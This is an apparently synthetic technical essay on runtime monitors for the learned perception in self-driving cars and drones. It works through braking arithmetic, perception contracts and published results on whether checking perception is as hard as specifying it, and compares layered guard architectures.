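# Do Perception Monitors Solve the Specification Problem or Only Move It?

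## What perception monitors are and why verified controllers need them

A perception monitor runs beside the perception software of a self-driving car, aircraft or robot and checks that software's output during operation. It either passes the output on or raises an alarm, after which the system switches to a simpler behaviour, such as braking. Interest in monitors comes largely from a gap in the safety proofs for these systems. Engineers can often prove that the controller, which steers and brakes, will avoid a collision if the software that interprets the camera images is accurate to within some margin. They cannot prove that the software stays within that margin, because nobody has defined mathematically what it means to perceive a street correctly. A monitor instead looks for signs of trouble while the system runs. Critics object that the monitor needs the same missing definition, and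 defenders answer that it makes the specification problem smaller, or at least measurable.

### Perception and action

Engineers usually split an autonomous system into perception and action. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this split for a self-driving car. The perception system uses data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) to build a world model, a running estimate of the road layout and the positions of other road users and obstructions. The action system calculates driving decisions from the world model. A traditional control system does not need such elaborate perception, because its sensors measure the relevant quantities directly. A camera outputs only pixels, so a neural network has to extract information such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead" from them. The network and the software around it form the perception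 component.

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu et al., 2025) describes the same division as a loop. A camera captures an image, and the perception component uses it to produce an estimate of the system's state, written s_est. The controller computes a command from s_est. The vehicle then moves, which changes the actual state s and therefore the next image. In the paper's example, an airplane taxies by camera. The state is its position, and the safety property is that its distance from the centre line never exceeds a limit d. While the system runs, the controller has access only to s_est and not to s, which engineers call the ground truth.

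Ideally, verifiers would prove the safety property for the whole loop. Realistic networks are too large for this, since they can have billions of parameters, and the images also depend on position, light and weather in ways that are hard to model exactly. Verifiers therefore replace the network in the proof with a statement about its errors, which Mitra and colleagues call a perception contract. In the simplest contract, the gap between s and s_est never exceeds a fixed number, the perception error bound ε. Verifiers then prove that the rest of the loop is safe for every estimate the contract allows, for which they can use decades of work on ordinary control systems. Separately, they have to show that the real perception component satisfies the contract, using data collected in simulation or on instrumented test runs, where the ground truth is available. Tools that verify neural networks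 do not help with this step, because the contract relates the network's output to the scene in front of the camera, and the network's input is only an image of that scene.

The finished proof therefore shows that the system is safe if perception stays within ε. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give a clear example in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They used the verification tool Verisig to check whether a model of an underwater vehicle would follow a pipeline on the ocean floor and steer around obstacles. The network that reads the sonar images was too complex to include in the model, so they assumed that its readings were accurate up to an error bound. For obstacles, they assumed |D_T − D_O| ≤ ε, where D_T is the true distance and D_O is the distance the detector outputs. They thought such assumptions would probably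 fail in operation, for instance when particles in the water degrade the sonar images.

### A braking example

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance, ignoring reaction delay, is v²/2a = 400/12 = 33.3 m. The controller's only rule is to brake fully as soon as the estimated distance to the obstacle falls to 40 m.

Let d be the true distance and d_est the estimate, and assume that perception never overestimates the distance by more than 6.7 m. Until the controller brakes, d_est is above 40 m, so d is above 33.3 m and the car still has room to stop. The car therefore always stops in time. The proof is complete, and its only weak point is the assumption about perception. If perception overestimates the distance by 10 m, the car starts to brake with 30 m left and hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

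Only overestimates matter here. An estimate that is too low makes the car brake early, which may annoy passengers and the driver behind but does not cause a collision with the obstacle. The size of the bound comes entirely from the controller's side. At 15 m/s the same rule tolerates an overestimate of 21 m, but at 22 m/s the car needs 40.3 m to stop and the rule fails even with perfect perception. This is one reason Mitra and colleagues prefer contracts in which the tolerated error varies with the situation over a single ε for all conditions.

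The example also assumes that the car can brake as hard as expected and that perception detects the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. An undetected pedestrian produces no distance estimate that could fall to 40 m. Ruchkin and colleagues list both kinds of assumption separately from the distance error, namely that the vehicle behaves as the dynamics model predicts and that the detector misses no obstacle. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, adds stale state estimates to the conditions that weaken such guarantees. At 20 m/s, an estimate that is 0.2 seconds old is 4 m too high, which is more than half of the 6.7 m.

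A broken assumption need not lead to an accident. If the obstacle is 200 m away and perception puts it at 210 m, the error exceeds the 6.7 m bound and the proof's guarantee no longer applies, but the car behaves exactly as it would have with a correct estimate.

### Specifications and labelled examples

Proving that the perception component stays within 6.7 m would require a specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines a specification as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". A verification tool takes the specification, a model of the system and a model of its environment, and returns a yes or a no, usually with a counterexample if the result is no. The specification for the whole car is easy to write, since the car must keep a minimum distance from every object. But Seshia and colleagues ask what the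 specification would even look like for the module that tells humans from other objects.

Pedestrian detection is the standard example of a perception task that is hard to specify. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and treats an unambiguous definition as an open problem. A car should also stop for someone in a wheelchair, who is not on foot. Even a perfect definition in words would leave a problem that *CAMUS* (2019) describes for images. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few such grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. Stating that a network found every pedestrian in an image requires knowing whether the image contains pedestrians and where they are. A method that extracted this from the pixels without error would already be the perception component engineers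 are trying to build.

"Estimate the distance to within 6.7 m" is a precise requirement as long as it can refer to the true distance. But the network receives only images, and engineers have no way to state the requirement as a condition on them. The specification problem is the lack of any such statement for tasks like "detect every pedestrian."

Labelled examples take the place of the missing specification. People mark the pedestrians in a collection of images and train a network to reproduce the marks. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls the training data an implicit specification, though one without mathematical precision. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) argues that training data are not an adequate substitute. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, including those no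 engineer thought of, while a training set covers only the cases it contains, which are not guaranteed to be representative. Dangerous cases are often rare, so the set tends to contain few of them. Salay and Czarnecki also weighted each verification and testing method in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, by how strongly the standard recommends it, and found that only about half of the methods remain usable without a specification. That figure is for software whose workings people can inspect, so it overstates the share usable for neural networks.

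A common way around the difficulty, proposed by Seshia and colleagues, is to specify the behaviour of the whole system and leave the learned component without a full specification of its own. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) does this by analysing a perception component inside a simulated closed loop and checking the loop against a requirement on the system. The same approach makes the braking proof possible, but it leaves the 6.7 m as an assumption that someone has to check.

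### The main kinds of monitor

Most runtime checking measures a quantity and compares it with the requirement. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that this is not possible for perception. The car cannot check its distance estimate against the true distance, because if it had the true distance it would not need the estimate. It also cannot directly detect that it has overlooked an object, reported a "ghost" object that does not exist, or assigned an object the wrong class or size. Monitors therefore rely on indirect evidence, and they differ in which evidence they use.

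Some monitors check whether the input resembles the training data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A typical design uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the monitor rejects the image as unfamiliar. Older signal-processing methods compare noise and lighting with normal values, and can detect water droplets on a lens. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) count it as an advantage that developers can build such a check without access to the perception network. However, the check then contains no information about that network's particular weaknesses, and the network can still estimate the wrong distance from a familiar image.

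Other monitors examine the perception network itself. Cheng and colleagues describe one that records which neurons in a chosen layer are switched on for each training image. At run time, it raises an alarm if the current pattern differs from every recorded pattern by more than a set number of neurons. A simpler signal is a classifier's confidence score for its answer, but raw scores are unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits, it assigned a digit with a probability above 0.95 to around 4,000 of them. Developers therefore rescale the scores, or run the network several times with random parts switched off and use the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the task as predicting whether the network's road map is wrong in each frame. It also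 notes that earlier researchers could predict failures from the vehicle's motion and the number of detected objects, without looking inside the network, so a monitor that uses internal activity should at least do better than that.

A third approach is to check whether results agree with one another, over time or between sensors. At ten frames per second, the estimated distance to the stationary obstacle should shrink by about 2 m per frame, so a sudden jump of 12 m should raise an alarm. An estimate that is always 10 m too long passes this test, because it still shrinks at the right rate. A second sensor can catch this error. If radar measures 35 m and the camera network outputs 45 m, at least one of them is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues cite monitors that compare a network's output with lidar points or with the view from a second camera, and add that such comparisons suit tasks with a geometrical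 component. A simple distance sensor cannot distinguish a person from a cardboard box.

Finally, guards can override the system themselves. Some simulate each proposed action in the system's own world model, so they are only as good as that model. Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative is a guard with its own simple sensing, such as radar-based automatic emergency braking. In the braking example, such a guard would apply the brakes if the radar distance fell below the 33.3 m the car needs to stop, whatever the camera network estimated. Bloomfield and Rushby consider strong assurance feasible for such a guard within a narrow operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which engineers design a system, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

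Any monitor can miss a wrong output, such as an estimate that is 10 m too high, or raise a false alarm by rejecting an output that was good enough. Monitors can also fail as other software does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and alert overload as possible failures, and asks developers to specify what happens in those cases. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that monitors may share sensors or internal states with the components they check.

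Researchers have developed many monitoring methods but agree little on which to use. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, conclude that no single monitor covers all the safety risks, and recommend combinations. Their overview table lists eight of its sixteen methods as capturing OOD inputs and only three as capturing incorrect network outputs. Six of the methods were tested on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, which look little like street scenes. Ferreira and colleagues found the evaluation methods so varied, and some results so contradictory, that they drew no firm conclusions about which techniques work.

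### What follows an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. In the braking example, the worst moment for the estimates to go wrong is just before the car reaches the 40 m mark. The car then has the same 6.7 m before it is too late to brake, and it covers that distance in a third of a second. At ten frames per second, the monitor has three frames to notice the error and start the brakes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that developers write down, for each condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who or what has the authority to resolve the event. For the car, the assumption would be that perception overestimates by at most 6.7 m, the signal might be the difference between camera and radar, and the deadline would fall when 33.3 m remain.

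The fallback is a simpler behaviour that should be safe without the suspect output. The cleanest design, called a simplex architecture, switches from the high-performance controller to a simple one that engineers have verified. Ferreira and colleagues find this design hard to apply to vision-based systems, because the simple controller also needs to know where things are, and often only a neural network can supply that. When the cause of the error is known, the system can sometimes repair its perception and keep running, for instance by removing haze from the image or switching to a backup sensor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a function monitor with an anomaly monitor, whose alarms can make the vehicle reconfigure itself or continue with reduced functions until it completes a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

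Most studies of monitors, however, do not investigate what the vehicle should do after an alarm. In practice, the default is often to hand control back to a human driver or brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing over control is dangerous when a fast reaction is needed, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway.

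## The case that a monitor inherits the specification problem

As long as a monitor raises no alarm, the controller acts on the perception component's estimates. The safety proof therefore depends on what the absence of an alarm implies about those estimates. Critics argue that engineers who try to establish this face the same specification problem they added the monitor to avoid.

### What a correct monitor guarantees

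Let s be the true state, x the image the camera takes in that state, and h(x) the perception component's estimate. The monitor M receives x, and perhaps other sensor readings or the network's internal activity, and returns either "pass" or "alarm". M is correct if it meets the following condition:

For every scene in the ODD, if M passes the estimate, then |h(x) − s| ≤ ε.

In the braking example, only overestimates count, so any distance the monitor passes must be at most 6.7 m above the true one. A monitor that passes an estimate of 45 m when the obstacle is 35 m away violates this condition. An alarm never violates it, whatever the estimate was.

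With a monitor, engineers no longer have to assume that perception error always stays within ε. They assume only that the monitor raises an alarm whenever the error exceeds ε. This condition is logically weaker, because a perception component that never exceeds ε satisfies it with any monitor, and one that often exceeds ε can still satisfy it if the monitor catches every violation. While the monitor passes the estimates, they lie within the bound, so the controller's existing proof applies. After an alarm the fallback takes over, and engineers need a separate argument that it is safe from that point on.

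### Why the condition is hard to establish

The condition contains the ground truth s, which a perception monitor cannot read at run time, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so two designs remain. The monitor can estimate s itself and compare the result with h(x), but then it is also doing perception, and engineers need an argument for its accuracy too. Alternatively, it can test a stand-in, some property F that it can compute from the available data, such as the image's resemblance to the training images. The correctness condition then splits into two claims. The first is that the monitor passes an estimate only if F holds, which engineers can often verify like any other software. The second is that the estimate lies within ε of s whenever F holds, which in this example means that familiar images yield accurate estimates. This second claim still contains s and concerns the relation between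 images and streets, for which engineers had no mathematical description in the first place.

A technique in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues proves something about a network's outputs, but not that they match the street. Engineers run the whole data set through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one layer, plus a small margin. A verification tool then proves that no combination of values within these ranges leads to an unsafe output. During operation, the monitor checks that every neuron stays within its range. The proof is much easier than usual because the tool can ignore the image and all the layers before the monitored one. But engineers have to fix the set of unsafe outputs in advance. A distance estimate of 45 m is correct if the obstacle is 45 m away and dangerous if it is 35 m away, so no fixed set of outputs can represent "too far".

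The property a monitor checks in place of the specification may also lack a clear definition. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) explains that labelled data stand in for the missing specification, so monitors check whether new data are "distant" from the training data. The survey's conclusion lists how best to define this distance as its first open question on monitoring. The 2023 tutorial still describes "out-of-distribution" as an ambiguous concept and reports no rigorous approach to developing and validating detectors for it.

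The correctness condition must hold "for every scene in the ODD", but the tutorial notes that developers of complex systems often formalise the ODD incompletely and leave the rest implicit in the data set they collected. It is then unclear on which scenes the monitor has to be correct.

### The dilemma of Jha, Rushby and Shankar

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, present the objection as a choice between two unsatisfactory ways of building a monitor. They observe that conventional software can check whether a planned action is safe if it has an accurate world model. The monitor therefore needs a world model too, and the question is where it comes from.

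Some monitors are independent, meaning they use their own sensing and work largely without reference to the main system's plans. Examples include automatic emergency braking and a check that the car is still "on a freeway, in daylight". Jha and colleagues endorse such monitors because the monitors' task differs from the main system's and conventional software can plausibly handle it. But they also point out that if the main system gives a cyclist a wide berth, an independent lane-keeping function might steer the car back towards the cyclist.

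For overall assurance, Jha and colleagues prefer an integrated monitor, which evaluates the main system's plan several time steps ahead. Its world model has to resemble the main system's. If engineers build the monitor's model with conventional software, it will probably be less accurate than the main system's and cause false alarms. If it is just as accurate, the main system could have used conventional software too. If engineers build it with machine learning, they still have to work out how to assure a learned component. Jha and colleagues also object that a second learned system would be expensive, yet less trustworthy than the main one because it would receive less development and validation.

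In the braking example, suppose a monitor built from conventional software has its own distance estimate, which is never off by more than 10 m in either direction. To guarantee that the camera overestimates by at most 6.7 m, the monitor must allow for its own error, so it can pass the camera's estimate only if that estimate is at least 3.3 m lower than its own. If the monitor's errors are spread evenly between −10 m and +10 m, it rejects about two thirds of all exactly correct camera estimates. These false alarms disappear only once the monitor's largest error falls to 3.35 m. At that point its estimate is twice as accurate as the controller requires, so engineers could connect it directly to the brakes.

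This calculation assumes that the monitor checks everything the controller takes from the camera. In a real car the camera network also classifies objects, so an accurate radar would not make the camera unnecessary, and checking the camera's distances against the radar's would still be useful. The dilemma is strongest for monitors that have to check the whole world model.

Jha and colleagues respond by letting the monitor share the main system's model, or build a similar one from mostly the same sensors and software. They then concentrate assurance on that model. The system uses the model to predict what the sensors will report next. Small prediction errors suggest that the model matches the world, and large ones count as a surprise the system must resolve. The assurance argument rests on the claim that small prediction errors guarantee a "safely approximate" model, meaning that any action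 that is safe in the model is also safe in the world.

Jha and colleagues describe how this claim could fail. Suppose the system is blind to red cars. Its sensors report none, so its model contains none and predicts none, and the next sensor readings confirm the prediction. The prediction error stays small until the vehicle hits a red car. A sensor that places every object 10 feet too far to the left would be another such fault. They call these faults systemic and require developers to exclude them before deployment. This monitor uses prediction error instead of familiarity as a stand-in for the truth, but it still needs a proof that connects the two.

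### What practitioners report

The difficulty also appears in companies that build such systems. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people recruited from five companies, including function developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academic researchers. The companies worked on telecommunication networks, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and the optimisation of deep learning. The interviews were loosely structured and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers sorted 117 statements about specifying training data and 77 about specifying monitors into 17 challenges in six groups.

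Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics or limits for a monitor. One asked what confidence score would ensure a correct classification. Four could observe only the model's inputs and outputs, so they could not describe how it fails, and a monitor's designer needs to know which failures to look for. Interviewees also lacked a measure of how varied a data set is. One had to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Heyn and colleagues list this missing measure as a challenge for both training data and monitors. This directly supports the critics, since the same gap makes both harder to specify.

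Other findings have little to do with specifications. One interviewee's supplier refused to reveal how the network worked. In-car computers have little spare capacity for monitors, and passing detections through a "second opinion" made the system miss a larger share of real objects. Better contracts and hardware would ease some of these problems without a new definition of a pedestrian.

One interviewee complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead". This resembles the critics' thesis, but the interviewee was objecting to relying on the monitor alone and wanted the model and the monitor to provide safety together. The study is also small, and company contacts suggested the interviewees. It is evidence that monitors are hard to specify, but Heyn and colleagues did not compare this difficulty with that of specifying the perception component, so their results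 cannot show the two are equally hard.

### Three versions of the thesis

"The monitor only moves the specification problem" can mean three different things:

- Some claim about the truth always remains, whatever monitor engineers add.
- The remaining claim is no easier to establish than the original one.
- The total burden grows, because engineers now have one more component to assure.

Critics can be right about the persistence of a truth claim and wrong about its difficulty. Each version needs its own test.

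### Does a claim about the truth always remain?

Any monitor that passes at least one estimate does so based on sensor data that different scenes can produce. An obstacle 2 m tall at a distance of 45 m fills the same height in a camera image as one 1.56 m tall at 35 m. If the two images are otherwise identical and the perception component outputs 45 m for both, a monitor that has only the image must return the same verdict in both scenes. Passing the estimate is then correct only if the scene with the smaller, closer obstacle never occurs, which depends on the streets and cannot be established from the image.

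In runtime verification theory, a monitor's verdict depends on a model of the system, and someone has to make sure that this model is right. In *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, a monitor returns "true" or "false" only if the answer is the same in every execution compatible with its observations, and "?" otherwise. The model determines which executions are compatible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise states that the validity of monitors derived from formal specifications depends on the representations that turn physical and neural states into events the monitor can observe.

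This version of the thesis is true, and it follows from the form of the correctness condition. Any monitor that passes anything relies on a premise that connects its data to the world, but so does every sensor. A verified cruise control assumes that the measured speed is close to the real speed, and engineers do not usually regard it as unverifiable for that reason. They calibrate the sensor, study how it fails and defend the assumption with evidence. A monitor can still be useful while relying on such a premise, depending on how hard the premise is to defend.

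### Is the remaining claim as hard as the original?

A monitor that always raises an alarm meets the correctness condition, because it never passes an estimate and so never passes a wrong one. Engineers could write it in one line of code without defining a pedestrian, but the car would be useless because it would always be in its fallback. The correctness condition alone is therefore far easier to satisfy than the original requirement on perception, and the difficulty is satisfying it with few alarms.

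Formal work on monitoring often includes this second requirement in its definitions. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) deals with monitors that collect reports from several machines when some reports may never arrive. It counts false alarms as errors, as well as false all-clears, so a monitor cannot meet the definition by raising an alarm whenever a report is missing. Under this definition, no monitor can always be right, always reach a definite verdict and always answer in time if the property it checks depends on events from at least two machines.

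Engineers need ground truth to count misses, but they can count alarms on any road without knowing what was there. The total number of alarms is an upper limit on the number of false alarms. At ten frames per second, a monitor judges 36,000 frames per hour. If it raises an alarm on one frame in a thousand, it raises 36 alarms per hour, which engineers can measure by driving.

Unlike the perception component, the monitor can also abstain. Perception has to produce an estimate even in heavy rain at dusk, but a monitor can pass only the estimates backed by strong evidence, such as close agreement between camera and radar in clear weather, and reject the rest. Such a monitor does not solve perception, and its usefulness depends on how often it rejects estimates and how much disruption the fallback causes.

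Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, derive a limit on how well a checker can meet both requirements. They study gates that admit or reject the actions a planner proposes, when the sensors reveal the state only partly. Take the action "keep driving for another 0.1 seconds" in the braking example. With the obstacle 45 m away, it is safe. With the obstacle 35 m away, it leaves 33 m, which is slightly less than the car needs to stop. Now define three quantities:

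- α is the probability that the gate admits the action in the dangerous state.
- β is the probability that the gate rejects the action in the safe state.
- δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two states, from 0 if the data look the same in both to 1 if they always differ.

Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ ≥ 1. The gate's decision depends only on the data, so its probability of admitting the action can differ by at most δ between the two states. It admits the action with probability 1 − β in the safe state and α in the dangerous one, so α ≥ 1 − β − δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

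If the data are the same in both states, α + β is at least 1. A gate that always rejects has α = 0 and β = 1, and a gate that always admits has the reverse. If δ is 0.9 and engineers tolerate an α of 1%, the gate must reject the safe action at least 9% of the time. This supports the critics wherever scenes are ambiguous, because a monitor cannot recover information that the data lack. But the limit weakens as δ approaches 1, and engineers can raise δ by adding a sensor. Wan and colleagues also name ways to operate safely without resolving the ambiguity. Engineers can prove in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, restrict the system to actions that are safe in both states, or switch to the fallback.

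The best evidence that checking can be about as hard as perceiving comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, although many researchers had considered detection easier. If a detector either rejects or correctly classifies every image altered by up to size r, then one can build a classifier that correctly classifies every image altered by up to r/2, without rejecting any.

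The classifier receives an image that someone has altered by at most r/2 and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's answer. Otherwise, it searches all images within r/2 of the one it received for one that the detector accepts. At least one always exists, because the unaltered original is among them. Any image the search finds is within r of the original, since each of the two steps is at most r/2. The detector accepted that image, so its label must be right.

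Tramèr used this result to examine 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, one detector's claimed accuracy of 75% implied a classifier that would also reach 75% at the corresponding perturbation size, where the best real classifier reached 30%. Most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the detector.

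The result gives the critics only limited support. The search is far too slow for practical use, so the proof does not turn a fast detector into a fast classifier. However, the search needs no additional training data, which Tramèr argues current robust classifiers lack more than computing power. The factor of two also means that detection is somewhat easier. The proof covers only alterations whose size obeys the mathematical rules of a distance. Tramèr notes that it does not carry over to stickers placed on an object, whose size developers usually measure by the number of pixels they cover. Fog and unfamiliar vehicles fit the proof's setting even less. The definition also counts the rejection of an unaltered image as an error. Without that rule, a detector that rejects everything would be perfect and the equivalence would fail.

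The "no easier" result is therefore about settings where an attacker chooses the input or the sensors cannot distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one. It does not follow from the correctness condition, and it may be false for a monitor with better sensors or a tolerable number of alarms.

### Does the total burden grow?

A monitor adds work because engineers have to show that it is correct, fast enough and protected from faults in the rest of the software. An interviewee in the study by Heyn and colleagues said that if a safety-critical monitor shares a computer with a model that was not built to the same standard, developers have to design safe communication and memory protection between the two. With a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, engineers also have to support two claims instead of one, that the perception component is accurate on familiar inputs and that the monitor recognises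 which inputs are familiar. The accuracy claim now covers fewer scenes, so the total work could be smaller or larger than before.

A new component can add claims without adding to the overall burden, since it can make an old and difficult claim unnecessary. Wan and colleagues show this for planners. Their limit on the probability of a safety violation is the sum of three risks: that the true state lies outside the region the system considers possible, that the gate makes an error in its check, and that the proof made at design time fails. The planner does not appear in the sum, so developers can retrain or replace it, even with one that deliberately proposes dangerous actions, without a new safety argument.

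Perception benefits much less from this result. If the gate's check is deterministic and correctly built, it adds no risk of its own, and all the remaining statistical risk lies in the state estimate, which the perception component produces. A gate can thus free engineers from assuring a planner, but they must still justify the same claim about perception unless the gate gets its estimate from a simpler source, as Bloomfield and Rushby propose for their guards.

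The extra work can also recur. Developers have to rebuild and reassess a monitor that relies on recorded neuron activity each time they retrain the network. A monitor that checks the network against radar can be kept after retraining, although the number of alarms may change. Wan and colleagues warn against a gate that skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, because a bad planner could bypass the gate by always reporting high confidence. A perception monitor that relies on the network's own confidence has a similar weakness.

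Jha and colleagues argue that the burden can shrink considerably. Studies they cite estimate that demonstrating acceptable safety by driving alone would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of test miles. Their approach needs tests only for systemic faults, such as blindness to red cars, because the run-time check is supposed to handle rare local errors. They suggest that a few million simulated miles, some with simulated rain and fog, could provide reasonable assurance. Simulation provides the ground truth, so testers can compare the system's world model with the scene that produced the images. If the estimate is right, the required mileage falls by a factor of about a hundred or more. But the paper is purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study behind the figure, and the saving requires that large prediction errors appear whenever something is wrong. Jha and colleagues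 call assessing this a critical next step, and suggest introducing faults in simulation to see whether the system notices them.

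## The case that a guard can be assured where the perception cannot

A monitor is hardest to assure when it has to judge everything the perception component outputs. Supporters of layered designs instead leave the learned perception unproven and add a simpler guard, with sensing that engineers understand, to keep the system safe even when the perception is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set out this view in detail and explain why it fits some systems much better than others.

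### Dependability and trustworthiness

Engineers can gain confidence in a system with learned components in two ways. They can try to assure the learned components themselves, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective. For a pedestrian detector, they might list the hazards, collect training data that cover each one, and test whether small changes to an image alter the output. They can also trust the learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler components that keep the system safe, which is the dependability perspective. Most real designs fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how much the assurance case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use) relies on the learned parts.

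Bloomfield and Rushby take a dependability perspective because classical safety engineering requires a near-complete understanding of every critical component, and nobody has that for a network with millions of weights. In classical practice, engineers identify the hazards, write requirements that remove or reduce them, and show that the software meets those requirements. They also separate the safety functions from the rest of the system, so that the part needing the highest confidence stays small. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome trustworthiness methods as good practice but do not think they provide enough assurance yet. Robustness guarantees, for instance, have so far worked only for relatively simple networks, and a robust network can still be wrong.

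Testing alone cannot replace this understanding. Airliners must not suffer a catastrophic failure more than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers test a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about one half. Showing that an airliner meets this limit by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or more than 110,000 years. Self-driving cars may need to be about as reliable. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over ten deaths per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect the public to demand a rate at least 100 times lower. At an average of 25 mph, that rate would be about one death in 400 million hours.

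Prior confidence that a system has no faults greatly reduces the testing it needs. If engineers are already 95% confident, then after n hours without a failure they can expect about 10n more hours without one. They can also proceed in stages. A new system with few copies in service might have to run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and experience from that year would support the next one. The factor of ten depends on knowing how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that it does not apply to learned components. It can apply to a small guard made of conventional software, which is the main reason to base the safety argument on the guard.

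### Assuredly and unassuredly guarded systems

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if its guards can check and enforce every critical property without using AI or machine learning to perceive the world or choose actions. If a guard depends on learned components, usually for perception, the system is unassuredly guarded.

Their clearest example of an assuredly guarded system is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system measures the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave.

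Suppose the drone can slow down at 3 m/s² and its navigation is never off by more than 5 m. At 15 m/s towards the boundary, it needs 15²/6 = 37.5 m to stop, so the guard has to intervene when the measured distance falls to 42.5 m. At 3 m/s, it can wait until 6.5 m remain. The calculation has the same form as the braking proof, with 5 m as ε. But this bound applies to a navigation receiver, whose errors engineers have studied for decades, and the argument does not depend on the camera images. The guard also raises few false alarms, because it intervenes only near the boundary.

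The geofence works because the safety requirement depends only on the drone's own position. The drone could still crash into a person inside the fence, so someone has to keep people out or show that a crash there would do little harm. Designers can often choose the task so that a simple requirement is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on rails or a dedicated track instead of sharing the road, so that it would not need sophisticated perception. Many robots can work inside similar "virtual cages".

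A car in ordinary traffic cannot use this solution, because its safety depends on the positions of other road users. A guard that checks planned manoeuvres needs a model of those road users, which cars usually build with machine learning. To assure this model in the traditional way, engineers would need a statement of what it must represent and how accurately, a list of dangerous inaccuracies, and an implementation they can check against both. Bloomfield and Rushby note that typically none of this exists, so they class such a car as unassuredly guarded and do not dispute the critics' diagnosis for such systems.

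### Eight ways to arrange perception and guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, which combine two kinds of guard. A backup guard has its own conventional sensing and can override the commands sent to the steering and brakes. An action guard is conventional software that checks each planned manoeuvre against a world model.

| No. | Design | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned perception and planning, no guard | No |
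| 2 | Learned perception and planning with a backup guard | Yes, if the guard covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
| 3 | Action guard that uses the main system's world model | No |
| 4 | Action guard on the main world model, with a backup guard | Yes, through the backup guard |
| 5 | Action guard with its own learned perception and world model | No |
| 6 | Two different learned perception systems that build one world model, with an action guard | Weakly |
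| 7 | Two learned perception systems, one world model, an action guard and a backup guard | Yes, through the backup guard |
| 8 | Design 7 with several backup guards and a detector that selects among them | Yes, if engineers can assure the detector |

Every design with a "yes" contains a backup guard that uses no machine learning. A single backup guard is enough for the drone, but its coverage is doubtful for a car. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and a guard against forward collisions addresses only some of these. Human accidents may also be a poor guide to how autonomous cars fail.

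Engineers can verify an action guard that shares the main system's world model (design 3) without making the system safe. They can prove that the guard calculates stopping distances correctly. But if perception overestimates the distance by 10 m, as in the braking example, the guard uses the same wrong estimate and does not intervene. If perception misses a pedestrian, the guard has nothing to check. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of two proposals, a "Safety Force Field" that keeps a car from creating unsafe situations and REDriver, which checks planned trajectories against Chinese traffic laws.

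Bloomfield and Rushby rate an action guard with its own learned perception (design 5) no higher than design 3. When the two world models differ, the error may be in the guard's, and engineers have no better argument for one model than for the other. Jha and colleagues' dilemma about monitors applies here too, since a second learned system needs assurance as much as the first.

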